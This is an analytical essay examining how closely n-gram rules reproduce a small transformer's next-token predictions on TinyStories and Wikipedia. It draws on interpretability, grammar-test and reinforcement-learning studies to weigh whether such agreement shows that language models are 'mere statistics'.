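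For back-off, which involves no such choice, there is no bound, because its agreement is lower than the transformer's accuracy. Every match could in principle be at a token the transformer got right. The suffix rules' agreement of 65.6 percent is also too low to give a bound. In the Roxy trace, though, the transformer got about 39 of its 55 predictions right, and the best-fitting suffix rule agreed with about 32 of those and about ten of the 16 errors. These counts come from a single short passage, but they show that an n-gram rule can share many of the transformer's errors even when the published totals don't prove it.

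The 78.0 percent comes from 100 stories, while Nguyen describes the 69.6 percent only as accuracy on the validation set, so the two figures may cover different stories. If the 100 stories were easier than average, the bound would be too high. This problem doesn't arise for the models he trained for a single pass, because he measured both quantities on samples of 100 stories. For those models the bound is higher, at 40 percent of errors for 160 million parameters, 35 percent for 420 million and 34 percent for 1.4 billion.

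The bound falls as model size increases because the larger models were more accurate while agreement stayed the same. The rules may have matched fewer of the larger models' errors, or the bound may simply have become looser. Telling which would require separate agreement figures for correct and incorrect predictions.

Some shared errors also occur at easy positions. Predicting "there" after "Once upon a time," was an error in the Roxy story, but any good predictor would have made it. Such errors should be a minority, though. If easy positions make up 60 percent of the text and a model is right at about 97 percent of them, they account for only about 1.8 of its 30.4 percentage points of error.

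### What might remain at the harder positions

Easy tokens could make overall agreement much higher than agreement on the harder ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 percent of the positions in the stories are easy and that the best-fitting rule matches the transformer at 97 percent of them. The easy positions then contribute 0.60 × 0.97 = 0.582, or 58.2 of the 78 points of overall agreement. The other 40 percent of positions contribute the remaining 19.8 points, so agreement there is 19.8 ÷ 40, or about 50 percent.

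| Easy share of positions (invented) | Agreement at easy positions | Agreement at the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 97% | 65% |
| 50% | 97% | 59% |
| 60% | 97% | 50% |
| 70% | 97% | 34% |

Overall agreement is 78 percent in all four rows, so a reader can't tell from the total whether the rules match the transformer at two thirds of the harder positions or at one third.

Easy correct answers can't account for all of the agreement in the illustration, because some of the matches are shared errors. In the 60 percent case, suppose that the transformer is also right at 97 percent of the easy positions. Its overall accuracy of 69.6 percent would then mean that it is right at only about 29 percent of the harder ones. Since the rule matches it at 50 percent of the harder positions, at least two fifths of those matches would be shared errors.

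Back-off provides a check on the assumptions. If it also matched the transformer at 97 percent of the easy positions, those positions could make up at most 58 percent of the stories and 45 percent of Wikipedia, because a larger share would push its total agreement above the measured figure. The easy share could be larger only if back-off often misses tokens that better predictors easily get right. It probably misses some, because it favors long phrases even when they are rare.

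### How to measure it

Someone judging an agreement figure should ask for it to be split by the transformer's entropy, with the share of positions in each band. The bands should be the same for every ruleset and should not be based on the rules' entropy, which is always zero when a pattern has a single match. A second split by the gap between the top two tokens would separate real disagreements from near-ties. Each band should show agreement separately for tokens the transformer got right and wrong.

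These numbers need a reference point, because no predictor can be expected to match a transformer every time two tokens are nearly equally likely. The natural reference is a second transformer with the same design and training text but a different training order. If two such runs agree at only 55 percent of high-entropy positions, a rule that agrees at 50 percent is close to the best we could expect. If the two runs agree at 90 percent, the same rule misses many predictions that training reliably produces.

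The rate at which two runs of the same model agree is a reasonable ceiling on how often a rule fixed in advance will agree with either run, though not a mathematical limit. A rule chosen after seeing one run's predictions can exceed that rate by matching its arbitrary predictions. If the best-fitting rule agreed with a transformer more often than another run of the same model did, that would be a sign that the rule was selected to fit that run, not that it describes the model unusually well.

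No published study appears to give top-1 agreement between training runs for models like these. Fehlauer and colleagues report Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be converted into top-1 agreement. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares different runs' choices, but for answers to multiple-choice questions. The choice of runs also matters. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that two of the nine additional Pythia runs with 410 million parameters were far from all the others, after sudden jumps in their training loss. One of the two was among the five that Fehlauer and colleagues used, so it affected four of their ten pairs at that size.

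*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) measured how often a smaller predictor's top token matched a larger model's, using 10,000 tokens that the larger model had generated.

| Larger model and task | Smaller predictor | Same top token |
|---|---|---|
| 97 million parameters, general text | Transformer, 6 million | 88% |
| | Counts using one token of context | 5% |
| 11 billion, translation | Transformer, 77 million | 75% |
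| | Transformer, 800 million | 82% |
| | Counts using one token of context | 20% |
| 11 billion, summaries | Transformer, 77 million | 65% |
| | Transformer, 800 million | 74% |
| | Counts using one token of context | 23% |
| 137 billion, dialogue | Transformer, 100 million | 61% |
| | Transformer, 8 billion | 75% |

Even closely related transformers often disagree, so 100 percent is too high a standard for an n-gram rule. The 78 percent agreement between n-gram rules and a transformer isn't directly comparable to the 75 percent agreement between an 8-billion-parameter model and its larger relative, because the texts are different and the smaller transformers, unlike the n-gram rules, had to make their predictions without seeing the answer. Agreement also varies with the text and the model. Rules based on counts with one token of context agreed with the larger models at 5 to 23 percent of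 positions here, while the same kind of rule agreed with Nguyen's transformers at 30.0 percent in the stories and 24.3 percent in Wikipedia.

A useful comparison would have to test the rules and a second transformer on the same stories. Nguyen has already trained five models on TinyStories, so this would only require running two of them on the 100 test stories and counting how often their top tokens match.

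## What the disagreements contain and how much they matter

The best-fitting rule and the transformer have different top tokens at about 22 percent of positions in the stories and 35 percent in Wikipedia. Nobody has sorted these mismatches by cause, but three causes are likely. The transformer may be using text from further back than the seven tokens a rule can use. It may have learned something general about a kind of word or sentence, while a rule is based only on counts for particular tokens. Or two continuations may be about equally likely, so a tiny difference in probability decides which ranks first.

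### Thirteen mismatches in one story

Nguyen printed a token-by-token comparison for the story about Roxy the rhinoceros. When only suffix rules are allowed, the transformer and the best-fitting rule differ on 13 of 55 predictions. The full ruleset would probably remove some of these differences, since it matches the transformer more often.

| Story so far ends in | Transformer | Best-fitting suffix rule | Actual next token |
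|---|---|---|---|
| lived a rhinoceros | named | . | named |
| named Roxy. | R | She | R |
| loved to climb. | One | He | She |
| to climb. She | would | climbed | climbed |
| and hills. | One | (line break) | One |
| One day, | R | she | R |
| One day, R | oxy | emy | oxy |
| One day, Roxy | saw | was | found |
| found an | unusual | old | icy |
| found an icy | pond | lake | hill |
| icy hill. | She | (line break) | She |
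| icy hill. She | thought | was | had |
| hill. She had | never | a | never |

The transformer was right at seven of these positions and the rule at one. At the other five, they made different errors. One short passage is too little text to estimate how common each cause is, but it does provide examples of the causes.

### Text from further back

The name "Roxy" is the clearest case. It appears three times in the passage, and the first time, both predictors guessed "emy" instead of "oxy" after the "R". Only a full stop separates the first "Roxy" from the second. At the second "R", the best-fitting rule used "oxy. R", which has eight matches in the training text, and both the rule and the transformer correctly predicted "oxy". At the third "R", the last "oxy" is 18 tokens back. The transformer still predicted "oxy", but the rule went back to "emy".

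The Wikipedia article about a music video has a subtler example, this time with the full ruleset. A sentence begins with "G" just after the year 2006. The transformer predicted "aga", which would make "Gaga", and the rule predicted "r", but the text continues with "AC", for the television channel GAC. The last seven tokens are a space, the four digits of 2006, a full stop and the "G", so no rule could have used the article's subject. The transformer was wrong, but its guess makes most sense in an article about music.

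Two studies suggest that distant text often affects predictions, though neither tested a limit as short as seven tokens. In *Short-Context Dominance* (2025), Vakilian, Wang and colleagues took passages from six collections, including book chapters, government reports and meeting transcripts. They kept positions at which a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters correctly predicted the next token, with a probability at least 20 percentage points above that of its second choice. Then they hid all but the last 32 tokens and gradually restored the rest until the model was again correct and confident. The last 96 tokens or fewer were enough at 75 to 80 percent of positions, and the others needed more.

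This result supports the view that most prediction is local, but "local" here means up to 96 tokens, about 14 times the reach of Nguyen's rules. Vakilian and colleagues also left out every position where the model was wrong or unsure. When they required the whole next-token distribution to stay close to the original, the model generally needed more of the text.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) describes a test with much longer contexts, from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. In almost all settings, doubling the context raised the probability of the correct token at more than 40 percent of positions and lowered it at fewer. Many of these changes were presumably too small to alter the top token, so they would not affect top-1 agreement.

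One could measure how many of Nguyen's mismatches come from longer context by rerunning the transformer at each one with only the last seven tokens. If its top token changed to the rule's, longer context would be the likely cause, and if its top token stayed the same, the cause would have to be something else. Nguyen has already run a transformer with its context cut to between one and seven tokens, for a different purpose. Most of his training sequences also begin partway through a document, so the model has already been trained on some text with missing context.

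### Generalising beyond literal tokens

Predicting the right token in the table's first mismatch doesn't require a long context. The rule based on "lived a rhinoceros" predicts a full stop, while the transformer correctly predicts "named". Plausibly, many stories introduce other animals this way and then name them, and the transformer learned the pattern for animals in general. A wildcard in place of "rhinoceros" would match any word, not only animals. Nguyen speculates that rules built on categories of words instead of individual tokens might describe more capable models, but he has not constructed any.

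Sentence-pair tests provide better evidence of generalisation because they can include cases where local word statistics favour the wrong answer. In these tests, researchers write two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and check whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built 12,866 such pairs in 33 languages around words like "anymore" and "ever", which usually need a negation or a question. For example, "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. A 5-gram model can get this pair right if it has seen similar phrases, because "not" is only three words before "anymore". But it can't connect "no" with "ever" in "No child who saw the dog in the garden ever went back". Güven and colleagues' n-gram models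 became much less accurate as the distance between the two words grew.

| Model | Pairs the 5-gram gets right | Pairs the 5-gram gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 92.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Average of 12 multilingual models | 94.5% | 87.7% |

A model that followed the 5-gram's preferences would score zero in the last column. The neural models got most of these pairs right, but they were less accurate on them than on the other pairs. This gap shrank as model size increased in every family. The smaller models may have relied partly on local statistics, or the pairs that a 5-gram gets wrong may be harder for other reasons, such as being longer.

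The neural models in that test had seen far more text than the n-gram models. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* by training transformers and 5-gram models on the same text, a mixture of transcribed speech and simple writing of the kind children encounter. They tested both kinds of model on four kinds of grammatical rule that linguists have argued children could not learn from examples alone.

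| Rule tested, after 100 million words of training | 5-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" refers to | 43.4% | 73.1% |
| Where a question word can come from | 63.9% | 81.5% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 73.6% | 92.1% |
| Which verb moves to the front in a yes/no question | 57.5% | 51.9% |

The first row includes sentences such as "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where "herself" would be wrong even though "girl" is close by. The 5-gram did worse than guessing on this group, and the transformer did much better. But a transformer does not always generalise where counts fail. On yes/no questions, in the last row, the small transformer was no better than the 5-gram and close to chance. More training seems to help, because GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on far more text, reached 78.7 percent. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored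 above 90 percent on all nine subtypes in the test.

Any of this would hardly affect agreement on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues found that only about 0.07 percent of sentences in their child-oriented text contained "himself" or "herself" in a construction that settles what the rule is. If a model went from not knowing the rule at all to mastering it completely, and this changed one top token in each such sentence, its agreement with any fixed set of predictions would change by less than 0.07 percentage points.

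### Near-ties and noise

Several of the thirteen mismatches look unimportant. An icy pond and an icy lake suit the story equally well, and so do an unusual thing and an old thing. In a Wikipedia list of swallows, the transformer predicted "headed" after "Blue-", while the rule predicted "w", probably the start of "winged". Both are good bird names, though the actual name was "Blue-and-white swallow". The traces don't include the probabilities of the competing tokens, so we can't confirm that these were near-ties, but another training run of the same transformer could plausibly reverse some of them.

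The three causes overlap. In an example from Vakilian and colleagues, a model predicted "friend", a sensible continuation, when given a moderate amount of context, and "neighbour", the actual word, when given more. Words that are nearly tied given little context can be easy to choose between given more. Some apparent noise in the comparison with seven-token rules may therefore come from information outside the context those rules use.

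### How the mismatch moves as models improve

Late in training, the predictions of Nguyen's TinyStories transformer moved away from rules limited to four tokens or fewer but kept getting closer to rules that used six or seven. This fits the finding in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* that models track successively longer n-grams as they train.

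His finished models show much the same pattern. The next table lists, in order of accuracy, the four TinyStories transformers for which he reports final distances. Each distance is to the best-fitting rule when rules may use up to one, four or seven tokens.

| Transformer | Accuracy | Distance, 1 token | Distance, 4 tokens | Distance, 7 tokens | Agreement, 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, one pass | 63.2% | 0.692 | 0.398 | 0.275 | 77.9% |
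| 420 million, one pass | 65.9% | 0.711 | 0.411 | 0.274 | 77.9% |
| 1.4 billion, one pass | 66.9% | 0.718 | 0.417 | 0.274 | 78.2% |
| 160 million, four passes | 69.6% | 0.738 | 0.434 | 0.274 | 78.0% |

More accurate transformers are further from the one-token and four-token rules, but agreement and the distance to the seven-token rules hardly change. On Wikipedia, larger models are also further from the short rules. Agreement there rises by 1.2 points from the smallest and least accurate model to the largest, but this rise disappears when the rules are chosen by L∞ distance, which gives 67.8, 67.7 and 67.7 percent for the three sizes.

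Agreement stays the same while the model's accuracy improves, so it can't be tracking competence. These gains in accuracy are modest, and accuracy is itself a narrow measure of competence.

The sentence-pair results suggest one way this can happen. As a model improves, it gets more of the pairs that the 5-gram gets right, which raises agreement, and more of the pairs that the 5-gram gets wrong, which lowers it. The two effects can cancel:

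agreement = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

Here r is the share of pairs the 5-gram gets right, a is the model's accuracy on those pairs, and b is its accuracy on the rest. With r at 0.66, the two Gemma models in the earlier table would agree with the 5-gram on about 68 and 67 percent of pairs; these figures are approximate because the published accuracies are averages over languages. Yet the larger model's overall accuracy was 97.9 percent, against 87.9 percent for the smaller. A perfect model would agree with the 5-gram on 66 percent of pairs, slightly less than either. With Nguyen's rules, choosing the rule after seeing the model's predictions also helps to keep agreement flat.

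A growing mismatch with n-gram rules can come from memorisation as well as from skill. Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer on TinyStories for ten passes, long enough that it got worse on held-out stories. Its predictions from only two to seven tokens of context also got worse as this training went on, for both the training stories and the held-out ones. He interprets this as the model using its capacity to memorise whole stories and losing what it had learned about short phrases.

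### How much a few tokens can carry

Comparisons between two versions of the same model show that a small share of tokens can account for a large difference in ability. The most detailed, *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026), studied Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. In this method, the model writes solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the token choices in successful solutions more likely. The team compared two versions of the method, DAPO and SimpleRL. SimpleRL keeps the model closer to its starting point.

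First, they had each trained model answer problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. At every token of these answers, they compared the trained model's next-token distribution with the original model's. The two were almost identical at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. Yet training had raised scores on the 2024 competition from about 8 percent to 45 percent with DAPO and to 26 percent with SimpleRL.

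To find out whether the few changed positions were responsible, the team mixed the two models. In one direction, the original model generated the solution, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount. In the other direction, the models swapped roles. The team scored 32 solutions to each problem and varied how many substitutions they allowed before the model generating the solution finished it alone.

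| Competition | Training method | Main writer | Tokens changed per solution | Share of tokens | Score without swaps | Score with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Original model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Original model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
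| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Original model | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Original model | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained model | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

The counts exclude swaps that left the token unchanged. In every row, changing about a tenth of the tokens or fewer brought the main writer's score roughly to the other model's, and sometimes past it. The effect grew gradually as the team allowed more swaps, and even the first few made a measurable difference.

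Many of these token choices would look like near-ties to a human reader. Even where the two models' distributions differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was usually among the original model's top three. The original model's tokens were mostly plausible, and some meant much the same as the ones they replaced, but they still made the solutions go wrong. A mismatch therefore shouldn't be dismissed as noise only because both words fit the sentence.

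The small number of replaced tokens understates how much help the original model needed. Finding the positions to change required running both models at every token, so the choice of positions also depended on the trained model. Nguyen's best-fitting rules have a similar problem, since much of the information may be in the selection of the rules. A mixture that replaces tokens wherever the two models clearly differ should behave much like the trained model, so reaching that model's score is not surprising in itself. The experiment is informative because so few replacements were enough to reach it.

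The original model differed substantially from one trained to imitate written solutions at many more positions, so the high similarity isn't a general result of further training.

A training experiment in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* points to the same conclusion. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but let only the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy affect the updates. These tokens, such as "however", "since" and "suppose", often begin a new step in the reasoning. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

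| Model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Ignoring the 80 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy during training did not harm the smallest model and helped the two larger ones. Training the smallest model on only those tokens gave much worse results. The easy tokens that raise an agreement figure therefore seem to contribute little to learning to reason, at least in this kind of training. But entropy is not a perfect guide to which tokens matter, because the Qwen Pilot Team found that DAPO also changed some predictions the original model had been confident about.

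An older comparison found almost the same agreement as Nguyen's for the stories. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama-2 with Llama-2-chat, the version trained to answer users' requests. It took the chat model's answers to 1,000 requests and checked what the original model predicted at each token. The two models' top tokens matched at 77.7 percent of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the original's top three at 92.2 percent. Yet the models behave very differently when each generates its own text. Without special prompting, an original model of this kind may repeat the question or make up more questions.

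Lin and colleagues interpret the figure the opposite way, as evidence that training a model to be an assistant changes little. The tokens that shifted most were mostly words that expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while most words with factual content were unchanged. With three example answers and some general instructions in the prompt, original models could do about as well as some of the trained ones, which suggests that they already had much of the necessary knowledge. So a mismatch at 22 percent of positions can separate a model that answers from one that doesn't, but it doesn't show that the second model lacks the knowledge.

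The second model in each of these pairs started with the first one's parameters, so when they agree they are probably doing much the same computation. The n-gram rules and transformer in Nguyen's comparison share a training text but no parameters, and they can predict the same token through quite different computations. The paired-model studies show that high agreement is compatible with a large difference in ability, but not that the tokens on which n-gram rules and transformers differ are equally decisive. One could test this by letting a back-off model write a story and having the transformer replace a few of its tokens, but no published study appears to have done so.

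### Agreement over a whole passage

Agreement on single tokens also gives a misleading impression of how similar two longer texts would be. If two predictors agree at each position with probability p, and each position is independent of the others, the chance that they agree at n positions in a row is pⁿ. For 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence, this gives:

0.78²⁰ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent

0.68²⁰ ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04 percent

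The first figure is for the stories, and the second is for Wikipedia with rules chosen by L∞ distance. On the same assumption, a 220-token story would have about 48 mismatches, and the first would come after three or four matching tokens on average.

The independence assumption is wrong, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose half of all passages are formulaic, with 98 percent agreement at each token, and the other half have 58 percent. The average is still 78 percent, but the chance of 20 matches in a row is now about 33 percent, nearly all of it from the formulaic passages. If every passage instead mixes easy and hard tokens in the same proportions, say 12 tokens at 97 percent and eight at 50 percent, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent.

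Real stories probably combine the two patterns. In the Roxy trace, the transformer and the best-fitting suffix rule agree on the first 17 predictions, which cover the standard opening from "Once" to the end of "rhinoceros". After that, they never agree on more than seven in a row.

Transformers, like n-gram rules, can have a low chance of exactly matching another model's text. Two related transformers that agree at 88 percent of positions, the highest figure in the speculative-decoding tests, would match for 20 tokens only about 8 percent of the time on the same assumption. A mismatch also doesn't necessarily make a text worse, since a story can be just as good with a lake as with a pond.

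## Whether matching outputs makes a model mere statistics

When people call a language model "mere statistics", they can mean at least four different things:

- The descriptive claim: counts from the training text can reproduce the model's predictions.
- The mechanism claim: the model computes its predictions from such counts, which its parameters store in some form.
- The ceiling claim: the model can't do anything that n-gram rules couldn't also do.
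- The no-understanding claim: the model doesn't understand the text it reads and writes.

Nguyen's figures directly support only the descriptive claim, and even there the agreement they report is partly due to easy tokens and to selecting rules using the model's own predictions. We would expect high agreement if the mechanism claim were true, but we might expect it even if the claim were false. The ceiling claim covers everything a model can do, so agreement on children's stories supports it only if the result would hold for other text. The no-understanding claim also requires an account of what understanding is, which the agreement figures don't provide.

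*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives an example that helps distinguish these claims. A multiplication table covering every product from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. A child who has learned to multiply will match all 144 entries, so the table describes the child's answers perfectly within its range. But the child isn't looking anything up, and can also work out 13 × 12. A child who had only memorised the table would also match all 144 entries.

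### The deflationary case

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue against the deflationary view that a large language model is an enormous n-gram model. On this view, the model has learned which words tend to follow which, but has no grasp of the concepts or facts behind those patterns. The works they cite for the view include a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, best known for calling language models "stochastic parrots".

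Beckmann and Queloz accept that this view is the simplest explanation, and it fits a training task that rewards only next-token prediction. It also fits the measurements. N-gram rules that use a few recent tokens usually give the same first choice as the small transformer, and the four-number formula in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* accounts for at least half of the variance in every finished model tested.

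Some typical failures of language models also fit the view that they are mere statistics. Nguyen mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. A system that only recorded which words follow which would fail in the same way. He also cites several studies in which models did better on tasks when the relevant material was more common in their training text.

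A defender of the "mere statistics" view can add that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that models do more. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes as its null hypothesis that models memorise and repeat patterns from their training text. It finds that their abilities go far beyond what many critics of neural networks predicted, but that rejecting the hypothesis still depends on studying how models learn and what happens inside them. Evidence from inside models is therefore important to both sides.

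### N-gram machinery inside transformers

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the part of a trained transformer that predicts the next token from the current token alone, as a table of token-pair (bigram) counts would. They froze the model's parameters and trained a mask that either kept each one or set it to zero. They aimed to find a small set of parameters that would reproduce the bigram predictions. The mask did not apply to the embeddings, the parameters that translate tokens into lists of numbers and back.

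The table shows how closely the best subnetwork and the full model each matched the pair counts, measured by the correlation between their surprisals and those computed from the counts. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability.

| Model | Best subnetwork | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.961 | 0.737 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.964 | 0.690 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.983 | 0.650 |
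| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.987 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 large, 774 million | 0.986 | 0.583 |

In the largest Pythia model here, 0.17 percent of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.959.

A good fit proves little by itself, because the search selected parameters to match the pair counts. Chang and Bergen also found high correlations in networks with random parameters, particularly after adding trained embeddings. Removing the subnetwork is a better test. Without it, the models produced incoherent text that repeated one common token, while removing a random set of parameters of the same size and layout made almost no difference.

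So these transformers contain something that works like a table of pair counts, and they depend on it, which supports part of the mechanism claim. But the rest of the network changes the result considerably, and in the Pythia family more so in larger models. During training, the subnetwork's fit to the pair counts peaked more than two thousand steps after the full model's did. The subnetwork was still improving while the model's outputs moved away from the pair counts, so low agreement with a rule doesn't show that a model makes no use of it.

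Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found similar mechanisms in single neurons of the OPT family of transformers. In the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, 5,351 neurons acted as token detectors. Each responded to one to five tokens and almost never to any others. One detects "weather" in its various spellings, makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely to come next, and makes "weather" itself less likely. Other neurons detect sequences of two or three tokens.

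These neurons loosely resemble entries in an n-gram table, although a single neuron covers "he", "him" and "himself". Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to a token's position in the text regardless of the words, and these would have no equivalent in a table of phrases.

*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that for every n-gram model there is a transformer that gives every text exactly the same probability. For a 4-gram model, three attention heads are enough, each of which picks out one of the last three tokens. The proof covers kinds of attention that can ignore a token completely, but most working transformers use a softer kind that always gives every token some weight.

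The theorem shows that transformers can do at least as much as n-gram models, but the ceiling claim requires the reverse. In one sense, the reverse is trivially true. Svete and Cotterell allow any probabilities in an n-gram model's table, so Nguyen's transformer, which reads at most 2,048 tokens, is itself a 2,049-gram model. With his vocabulary, its table would need 32,678²⁰⁴⁸ rows for full-length contexts, or about 10⁹²⁴⁵, and TinyStories can supply counts for almost none of them. The ceiling claim is therefore interesting only if it is about tables filled in by counting real text.

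Training doesn't seem to turn transformers into good tables of this kind either. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) generated text from artificial n-gram models and trained both transformers and counting methods on 50,000 samples from each. In some of these models, the probabilities after each sequence were arbitrary. In others, they came from shared parameters, so what followed one sequence helped predict what would follow others. The next table gives each method's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities (lower is better).

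| Source of the text | Best counting method | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 6-grams, 8 symbols, arbitrary | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| 6-grams, 16 symbols, arbitrary | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| 6-grams, 16 symbols, shared parameters | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 12-grams, 256 symbols, shared parameters | 89.9 | 34.0 |

Transformers were much worse than counting at learning an arbitrary table, but far better when sequences were long and what they learned about one sequence applied to others. A simpler neural network built for n-grams scored 11.2 on the last row, so this strength isn't unique to transformers. A giant tally should have done better on the arbitrary table and worse on the long sequences, though these transformers were small and the text was artificial.

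### Agreement that both sides would expect

A transformer doesn't have to store counts for its predictions to match them. Suppose a phrase occurs 1,000 times in the training text, followed by "play" 600 times and "run" 400 times. If the model gives "play" probability p every time and "run" the rest, its total loss after this phrase is

−600 ln p − 400 ln(1 − p)

The loss is smallest, at 673 nats, when p = 0.6, the proportion in the text. At p = 0.9 it is 984 nats. Training therefore pushes the model's predictions hard towards the counts, whatever method the model uses to produce them. For a phrase that occurs once, followed by "play", giving "play" a probability of 0.6 instead of 1 adds only half a nat to the loss, so the pressure to match the count is weak.

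A transformer also reads the text before the phrase, so it might give "play" a probability of 0.9 in half of the stories and 0.3 in the other half. But its predictions after the phrase should still average about 0.6, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by shifting them all. Nguyen makes the same point about common contexts, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* argues more generally that a word which has often followed a given sequence is likely to do so again, so any model that learns the task will tend to agree with the counts.

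A likelihood ratio measures how much a match should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the match under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Here, the first hypothesis is that the transformer looks up counts, and the second is that it has learned something more general. The probabilities below are invented.

| Kind of position | Chance of a match if it looks up counts | Chance of a match if it has learned more | Ratio after a match | Ratio after a mismatch |
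|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrase, one dominant continuation | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| Counts favour the wrong word | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.125 |

Someone who is 50 percent confident that the model works by counting should move to about 51 percent after seeing a match on "Once upon a". A mismatch where the counts favour the wrong word should lower that confidence to 11 percent.

Even thousands of matches on common phrases can't decide between the two hypotheses, because neither predicts an agreement rate to within a point or so. Someone who thinks that transformers learn more than counts isn't committed to 95 percent agreement on those phrases instead of 98. If both hypotheses were that precise, likelihood ratios of 1.03 would add up over thousands of positions.

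Ordinary text has few positions of the second kind, so researchers have to construct them, as Güven and colleagues did with their sentence pairs. When the 5-gram model preferred the ungrammatical sentence in a pair, the neural models mostly preferred the grammatical one.

### Equal outputs from different processes

Even perfect agreement would not show how a model produces its outputs. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that holds a conversation by searching a very long but finite list. Its programmers have written down every conversation that could be typed within an hour and in which one side's replies are all sensible. Given the conversation so far, the machine finds the entries that begin the same way, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster",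 because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Philosophers now call such a machine a Blockhead and often compare language models to it. But if Aunt Bertha and the machine gave the same replies, nobody would infer that she was searching a list. Likewise, matching outputs don't show that a transformer works like an n-gram table. The machine's replies would also be sensible in every possible conversation, which is a far more demanding standard than agreement on 78 percent of the tokens in 100 stories.

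One can accept Block's narrower point, that outputs don't determine the process behind them, without agreeing with him about whether the machine is intelligent. In another of his examples, someone called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones seems brilliant only because the moves come from the grandmasters. Nguyen's best-fitting rules depend on the transformer in a similar way, since its own prediction determines which rule is used.

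Real networks provide a less extreme example. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* compares three kinds of network trained on the same text in the same order. One is a transformer. The other two, Mamba and RWKV, update a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. From the 80th training step on, the correlation between the networks' log-probabilities was at least 0.93, even between networks of different kinds. A model's predictions evidently depend much more on the text it learned from than on how it processes that text.

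A single network can also change how it produces its outputs while some of those outputs stay the same. Beckmann and Queloz describe grokking, in which a network apparently just memorises its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to solve new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests that a compact rule has replaced a long list of cases. The network answers the training examples correctly before and after the change, so a comparison limited to those examples would not reveal the change.

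### Stand-ins on unfamiliar data

A simple substitute for a model should therefore be tested on data that differs from the model's training data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. The strings had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the test was to predict a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening bracket.

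Researchers simplified a trained network's attention in several ways and checked whether it still made the same predictions. One method reduced the vectors that guide attention to four dimensions. On patterns of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training, this version matched the original almost 100 percent of the time. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers.

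A simplified model can also overstate how well the original generalizes. When Friedman and colleagues made the network attend to only one earlier bracket at a time, the simplified version did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

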